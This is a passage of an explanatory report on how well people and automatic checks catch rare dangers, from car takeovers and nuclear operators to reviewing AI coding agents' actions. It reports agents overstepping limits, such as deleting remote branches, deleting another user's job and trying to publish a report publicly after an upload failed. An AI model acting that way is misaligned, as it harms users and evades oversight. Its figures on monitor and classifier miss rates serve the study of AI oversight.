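The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors used the AI on some days and worked without it on others. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a fall of six percentage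 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors were experienced, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming, but the study was a before-and-after comparison and other things changed too. It included 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with or without it, so the doctors may have been busier and looked less carefully. When they used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original rate. This kind of AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, so that suggests something else was lowering the rate, such as the workload or a different mix of patients.

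Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have come to wait for the software to highlight a growth, and so searched less actively on the days without it. That would be closer to automation bias, and reminding them that the AI was off might reverse it, whereas lost skill would take practice to restore. Regularly testing the same doctors on the same recorded examinations could help distinguish the two.

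### Do training, accountability and experience help?

If people miss rare harms because they expect few of them and face few consequences for missing one, experience alone should not solve the problem. Changing their expectations or the consequences of a miss should help, but also cause more false stops. The evidence mostly fits these predictions.

Experience gives little protection. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how rarity affected them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and trained airport screeners both show the effect. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, experienced airline pilots also made both kinds of automation error. Some of them remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

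The evidence on urging people to try harder is mixed. According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth found that it had no effect. In one version of the Clock Test that Shalev describes, telling participants to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft would enter a danger zone, made no difference. In another, a telephone message after an hour encouraging participants to do better sharply improved their performance. But the call was also an interruption, and interruptions reduce the decrement even without encouragement. Waiting for the call also made these participants perform worse overall.

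Changing what people expect works more reliably. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts of frequent targets and giving people feedback. It also led to more false alarms, as the threshold explanation predicts. Falsely telling people that they have missed targets also makes them less strict about what they report as a target, though an employer could hardly do this for long.

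*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for finding rare targets reduced the effect of rarity, but that rarity still influenced people more than reward did. Some evidence also suggests that people motivated by the task itself are less affected.

Accountability has affected students and professionals differently. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 study, making pilots accountable in this way did not help. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful people already, so this does not show that telling pilots to feel responsible would have the same effect.

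In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems that the aid had failed to report. This is probably because wrong advice gives a trained person something specific to check, while an unreported problem gives no sign that anything needs checking. Working in pairs did not reduce either error. Bahner and colleagues found that letting people experience the aid's failures during training made them check it more, though still not enough.

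Long practice at recognising a particular target may prevent the vigilance decrement altogether. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could spot the target almost without effort. Their performance then stayed steady throughout the watch. Reviewers can practise this way for dangers that look much the same each time, but such practice is less likely to help with a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

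## How much time does a person need to step in?

To stop a rare danger before it does harm, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it. The system then takes time to respond. For example, a car keeps moving for a second or more after the driver presses the brake pedal.

A time budget has to cover all five stages. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) use the term "takeover buffer" for the time left over once a driver has taken control of an automated car. If the buffer is negative, the car alerted the driver too late.

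### Why is the average reaction time misleading?

A designer who allows just enough time for the average person leaves too little for everyone slower than average. Reaction times also have a long tail of slow responses, because nobody can respond much faster than average but some people take far longer.

In one driving experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take control, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. The table shows how many of these drivers would miss various time limits, assuming their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for data with a long tail.

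| Time the car allows | Share of drivers who are too slow |
|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the average) | 42% |
| 7 seconds | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% |

Even the 15-second limit would be too short in nearly 600 of every million takeovers. The real number could be higher, because a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all. The times measured in these studies also end when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, so they exclude the time the car then takes to respond.

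### How do nuclear plants allow for slow responses?

Nuclear regulators expect designers to plan for operators who do nothing at first. Before a plant can run, its owner has to show that it would survive certain accidents, such as a broken pipe. The safety analysis may count on (or "credit") an operator's action only if the owner can show that the operator would have enough time to take it.

In Britain, the usual minimum time allowed for a nuclear plant operator to step in is about 30 minutes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic systems alone to handle any fault that needs a faster response (*Early initiation of safety systems*, 2024). The 30 minutes begin when the plant alerts the operator. Western European regulators have a similar rule but count from when the fault occurs. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60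 for actions elsewhere in the plant, where somebody may have to walk to a valve.

ONR chose 30 minutes as a cautious figure because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. It did not base the figure on measurements of how long operators take. The rule requires designers to install automatic systems with enough capacity to last through those 30 minutes, for example enough cooling water. ONR accepts less time for some simple tasks, such as that of a crane driver who only ever has to stop the crane when an alarm sounds.

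Operators may start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but ONR says they should not be able to turn off a system that is working correctly while it is still needed. A restriction like that would have stopped the operator at Three Mile Island from cutting back the emergency cooling.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets no fixed number of minutes for operators to respond to an accident. Under the review guidance in NRC (2016), a nuclear plant's owner calculates the time available from how the plant would behave in the accident. The owner then estimates how long each step of the response would take, including acknowledging the alarm, finding the procedure and walking to any equipment outside the control room, and adds up these times. The time available has to exceed the total by a safety margin. One acceptable margin is the longest time an operator would need to recover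 from any single plausible mistake.

The owner then tests the estimate with real crews in a simulator. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and every crew must finish within the time available with the margin to spare. If the margin is under 30 minutes, the NRC examines the case more closely. If crews cannot meet the requirement, the owner has to change the design and should consider automation.

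An older American standard did give specific times. The American Nuclear Society published ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) to set the minimum time a design had to allow before it could count on an operator. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, report the figures:

| Expected frequency at one reactor | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Total for one manipulation |
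|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 minute, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 minutes |

These times came from simulator measurements and were set at the 95% level instead of the average, so about one response in 20 could still be slower. Operators get more time for rarer accidents, presumably because these are harder to recognise. The NRC warns that researchers validated the times on analogue controls, so they may not suit digital control rooms. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate and validate the time for each action.

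Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, think it is often too cautious to assume that operators will act only after 30 minutes. Korean safety analyses made that assumption for a break in one type of coolant pipe, although the NRC had accepted ten minutes for the American design on which the Korean plants were based. Assuming a later response makes the calculated accident worse, so the plant needs more protection elsewhere.

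Some American reactor owners made the opposite mistake of relying on operators too readily. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change at the Salem 2 reactor that left operators 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a new water supply before a tank ran low. The owner could not show that this was enough time. Its simulator could not reproduce the valve failure that would leave the least time, and its analysis had not allowed for operator error.

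In a 1982 estimate described in the NRC's *Item B-17*, staff assumed that automatic controls would fail once in every 10,000 times they were needed, and that trained operators would fail once in 100 times in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The staff called the uncertainties very large, but the figures show why regulators prefer automation at first and why operators are useful as a backup. If operators could step in after the automation failed, and their failures were independent of it, both would fail only once in a million times. In a real accident, the failures might not be independent, because the same broken sensor could mislead both the automation and the operators.

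### How quickly do drivers take over?

Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a video until the car asks for help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers took to respond to such a request or to a hazard on the road. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

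| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Sound alert instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 seconds |
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |

The results for closed eyes and sound alerts come from five or fewer studies each. The large effect of handheld devices fits other research by Zhang, in which people took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the alert.

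Drivers also take longer to take control when they have more time, because they use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position. A slower takeover can therefore be safer. Some drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or swerved dangerously.

Experiments often give drivers seven seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues note that the study usually cited for this figure found that drivers still had a poor understanding of the situation. The studies they reviewed recommended between five and 15 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 230 metres in seven seconds and 500 metres in 15, so giving drivers more time requires sensors that can detect trouble much further ahead. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm if they cannot yet see a problem.

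Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were probably testers already watching the road, so ordinary drivers absorbed in a film could be much slower.

### The Tempe crash, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. According to Phoenix New Times' *NTSB Report Suggests Uber's Backup Driver More at Fault Than Car*, Uber had not designed the system to brake automatically in an emergency and relied on the driver to do so.

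The driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators' findings give this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg |
| 1.2 | The system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path |
| About 1 | The driver looked up at the road |
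| 0.02 | The driver began to steer left |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

The system never correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time the system recognised that something was moving into the SUV's path, it was too late to avoid her by braking safely.

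The driver had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She began steering about a second after looking up, much faster than the average in the simulator studies. Almost all the delay came before she noticed anything was wrong.

A driver watching the road would probably have had enough time. At 39 miles an hour, a car braking firmly on a dry road needs about 22 metres to stop, so the driver has to brake at least 1.25 seconds before reaching the obstacle. With the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the total is about four seconds, less than the 5.6 available. A person might not have seen Herzberg in the dark as early as the sensors detected her, but METRO Magazine reports that the investigators also thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

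The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's distraction by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. ISHN, a safety magazine, reported that Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars and that managers rarely checked how the remaining operators behaved. Uber's design depended on one person staying alert while the car drove itself, although decades of research had shown how hard that is.

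### An aircraft that does not wait for the pilot

The US Air Force uses an automatic system, Auto GCAS, to prevent a common type of F-16 crash. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, focused on a target or unconscious from the force of a sharp turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying into terrain and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these.

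When a crash is imminent, Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up without any action from the pilot, though the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. The laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

The clearest evidence comes from cases in which the pilot could not have acted. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes cockpit video of one such rescue, in which a warning would have been useless because the pilot was unconscious. In other cases, the pilot might have recovered without help. The count of saves also excludes any unnecessary pull-ups, so it does not give a false-stop rate.

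Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighters, requires Auto GCAS to be designed to activate only when needed to prevent a crash. An automatic system can meet this requirement more easily than a warning can. If a pilot needs three seconds to respond to a warning, the warning has to sound three seconds before the last moment to pull up, so it will also sound in dives that the pilot was about to end anyway. An automatic system can wait those three seconds and act only if the pilot has not.

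### Time available and time taken

A person may have enough time to step in and still not use it well. ONR tells its inspectors that time is never the only influence on an operator's performance and may not be the most important. The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 and the staff at Knight Capital, for example, had several minutes but did not find the right response in time.

| Case | Time available | Time taken |
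|---|---|---|
| Tempe test car, 2018 | 5.6 seconds after the system detected Herzberg | 5.58 seconds to begin steering |
| F-16 with an unconscious pilot | Too little for the pilot to recover | None needed from the pilot |
| Patriot crew and the Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | The crew fired within that minute |
| Texas grid, 2021 | Nine minutes below 59.4 hertz | Four minutes and 23 seconds to recover |
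| Lion Air Flight 610, 2018 | About 12 minutes from take-off to the final dive | The crew never used the cut-out switches |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 40 seconds before unwanted positions reached $100 million | About 45 minutes to stop the orders |

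## Do people catch dangerous commands when they approve an AI agent's actions one at a time?

When the AI company Anthropic tested more than 1,000 people on a coding task, they approved about six out of every seven dangerous commands. Lack of time is seldom the problem when an AI agent asks for permission, because the agent waits until its user answers, and the user can look up an unfamiliar command or ask the agent to explain it.

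### What does a permission prompt show?

A coding agent is an AI model connected to a program that can carry out its instructions on a computer. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a failing test. The model writes a command to run the test, and the program executes the command and sends back the output. The model uses the output to choose its next step, such as opening a file or changing a line. One request can lead to hundreds of steps.

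Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which the user must approve most steps that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It can read files in the project's folder without approval.

Most approval prompts in commercial products show just the command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This doesn't tell the user what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

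Other harmful commands are easy to read but don't match what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

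### How many dangerous commands did people stop?

Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a separate AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier.

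Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the classifier with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

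The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people stopped only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those counts:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
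| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943 (from 89.0% to 89.6%). People stopped about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 11%), compared with 15% of those it caught. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

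The formula for a reviewer's value gives a rough estimate of what these catches are worth. Suppose each approval prompt takes five seconds of the user's time, which costs about eight cents at $60 an hour, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Ignoring false stops, approving every command manually is worthwhile if a dangerous command does more than about $600 of damage on average. That break-even average rises to about $15,000 if a classifier has already checked the commands. Manual approval can therefore be much better than no check but add very little to a good automatic check.

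People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. A long run of harmless prompts could cause this decline, just as people miss other dangers that are rare. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who clicked quickly had seen more prompts before the dangerous one, part of the decline may come from differences between testers.

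Something similar seems to happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers did not become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would make some of the extra trust reasonable.

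### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer who could lose a month of work to a bad command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used interviews and a survey and found that software practitioners were more reluctant to permit destructive actions or access to sensitive data than limited, low-risk actions.

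People who are careful in one part of their work may not be careful with approval prompts. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not.

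A more serious weakness of the experiment is that testers in an artificial project had little of the private information that helps people correct a machine. A real user knows which database holds live customer data and whether they meant "old branches" to include shared ones.

In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions at Anthropic, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who read the prompt could have corrected that error immediately. Anthropic had also found some of the 52 actions because an employee refused them, so people do catch real mistakes. Users may therefore catch more of the classifier's misses in their own projects than the six extra catches suggest, provided that they read the prompts.

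### Was the comparison fair to people?

A fair comparison also needs the rate of false stops, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic does not report that rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' sessions. Real users reject about 3% of all prompts.

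If the testers refused harmless commands at that 3% rate, they were about 4.5 times as likely to stop a dangerous command as a harmless one. For the classifier, the ratio would be more than 200. These figures are rough because they combine different people and different commands, and because a user may reject a harmless command for a good reason, such as preferring another approach. But the gap is large enough that false stops are unlikely to reverse the result.

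The choice of commands could matter more. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default. In its article, the company gives no examples of the dangerous commands and does not say who wrote them. If the commands resembled those Anthropic had built the classifier to block, the test was easier for the classifier than real work would be.

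In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found that auto mode's classifier missed far more on deliberately ambiguous tasks than Anthropic had reported for its own traffic.

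### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported a figure of 97%. Anthropic takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone does not show whether people catch dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the actions it checks. The rise in users' approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that they were reading less, or that the agent was proposing better commands. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, though a plan also gives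 them more to disagree with.

Many users avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python script to run, which is almost the same as approving everything.

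Anthropic's earlier usage data showed a similar pattern. New users let every action run automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users had rules that allowed every command beginning with "python".

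People may choose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used it for that reason, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may come from fatigue or time pressure.

Users may cause more trouble by turning off approval prompts than by misreading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and judged that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. A few reports involved both problems.

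### Do manually approved sessions cause more harm?

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

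These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the difference could come from how the safety systems chose which sessions to flag. Suppose both modes have the same number of sessions, and each has 63 seriously harmful ones, all of which are flagged. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many sessions there were in total.

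Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. A session with manual approval can include commands the user approved in advance with a broad rule, so some of the harm may have come from commands nobody reviewed. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier prevents harm.

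### Have other researchers found the same?

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer stopped the agent in 90.3% of artificial cases where it went beyond what the user wanted, close to the 89% for Anthropic's classifier. They do not report how many such actions people stop. Two academic experiments measured this, and in both, people did much better than Anthropic's testers.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor the file report.csv. The recipient and the file name looked fine, but the agent had copied the raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

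Participants who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. Others saw the original restriction, the relevant history and a sentence describing what the action would do, and they stopped 76%. This second group also refused more harmless requests, 14% compared with 8%, and took about twice as long over each decision. They were better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, not just more suspicious. Their d′, which measures this ability, was about 1.8, compared with about 1.3 for the first group.

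Most of the improvement came from showing the information at all. With a plain chronological log of the same facts, participants stopped 68% of unsafe requests, and the further gain from organising those facts could be due to chance.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks they had assigned. Participants who reviewed every action stopped 60% of those seven. In another group, a model handled eight of the harmless actions, so participants reviewed only the other ten, including the seven they should have refused. They stopped only 54% of the seven.

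| Experiment | Harmful share of prompts | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, history and consequence shown | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, person approves every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Yan, model refers some actions to the person | 70% | 54% | 3% |

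How rare unsafe requests are probably explains much of the difference between Anthropic's result and the others. Participants in the two academic experiments also made far more false stops than a real user would tolerate. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would produce nearly 190 false stops for each unsafe request stopped, and users would soon become less strict or switch it off.

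The experiments also differed in what counted as harm. Many of the actions in Yan's study were mild, such as buying $12 travel insurance, and some participants may have approved them because they liked the idea. When every action needed approval, 88% of participants allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Liking the idea would not explain why a tester at Anthropic approved a clearly dangerous command. But Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger from the prompt's text, whereas Yan described each action in plain language.

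Participants in Yan's study felt in control whichever system they used, including one that stopped fewer unwanted actions than the others. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Looks Fine to Me* that people were often confident when they had missed hidden defects in an agent's code. Users' sense of control is therefore a poor measure of whether their approval protects them.

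### When should a person still approve the command?

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. In March it said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

The advice makes sense even though the testers did so badly. A mistake on a live system can easily cost more than $15,000, the point at which a second check by a person became worth its cost in the example above, and the person responsible for the system may know things that the classifier does not. If users approve only a few such changes a week, they are also less likely to get into the habit of clicking yes. But nobody in these experiments was guarding their own live system, so there is still no measurement of how many dangerous changes such a reviewer would catch.

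## Do people do better by reviewing an agent's plans, watching it work or checking its results?

Instead of judging one command at a time, an agent's user can approve a plan before the work starts, watch the agent and interrupt it, or check its results. Nobody seems to have compared the three in a single experiment, but the evidence suggests that they catch different mistakes. Reviewing a plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task. Watching helps when an agent gradually goes off course, but rarely when a single command does the damage. Checking results works best when they have not yet taken effect and their faults are visible in the finished work.

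### What does a rejected plan show?

Claude Code can propose a plan before it changes anything. The plan might list the files the agent would edit and the tests it would run, and the user can accept or reject it. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests, and Anthropic sees this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more.

The gap is less impressive than it looks, because one plan can cover many requests. If a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each of a task's 16 requests, the chance of rejecting at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. Rejections probably cluster in certain tasks, so reaching 39% would take more than 16 requests, but a long task can have hundreds. Users may therefore disagree with the agent about as often per task whether they review plans or individual requests.

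A rejection also doesn't mean that the user found a mistake. One developer might reject a plan because it uses an unfamiliar library, and another because the agent has confused the test database with the live one. Only the second rejection prevents serious harm, and Anthropic does not report how many rejected plans were harmful. Users can also be choosy about plans because the agent has not started the work. To measure how carefully users check plans, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in some of them and count how many users noticed, as Anthropic did with single commands.

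There are still good reasons to expect people to do better with plans. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which the user knows more about than anyone else, while a command often shows only how the agent is doing it. In a June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Users also see far fewer plans than commands, and they send back two in five plans, so they are not in the habit of accepting everything.

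But a plan cannot cover what the agent will do when something unexpected happens. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked it. A user reviewing the plan beforehand would have seen only the upload to the internal drive and had good reason to approve it.

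### Whose judgement goes into the plan?

Agents often ask their users to choose between approaches. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), this was the most common reason Claude Code stopped work on its own initiative, and explained 35% of these stops. If users nearly always pick the approach the agent favours, these choices give them less control than they appear to.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to study data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised farms' productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

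Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions each analyst had to make:

| Decision | One defensible option | Another defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative | Only farms in the programme |
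| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Expand the programme | End it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

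On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. They chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions, and in the other 28% the analyst would have chosen the same option whatever the agent preferred.

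Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, though a trial of 50 people could have missed a moderate difference.

### Were the analysts wrong to follow the agent?

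Both options were defensible in every decision, so analysts ended up with a reasonable method whether or not they followed the agent, and the 86% is not an error rate. Overrides here can't be counted as good or bad, because there was no correct answer to compare them with. The bail judges and hotline staff faced questions with answers that researchers could later estimate or look up.

Following the agent may have been sensible, because an analyst who hears a good argument for one of two reasonable methods, and none for the other, has some reason to choose the first. The trial does not show whether people would follow a knowledgeable colleague just as readily.

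The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that do have right answers. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If that comparison is fair, taking the agent away to protect the analysts' independence would have left the cooperative with much worse analyses.

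Organisations often keep a person in charge because they want that person's judgement on questions the data cannot settle, but in this trial a coin flip settled most of those questions. The researchers also warn that if many teams use the same model, its preferences could produce a false consensus. For example, if ten teams all measured yield per hectare because the same model suggested it, their agreement would look like ten independent confirmations.

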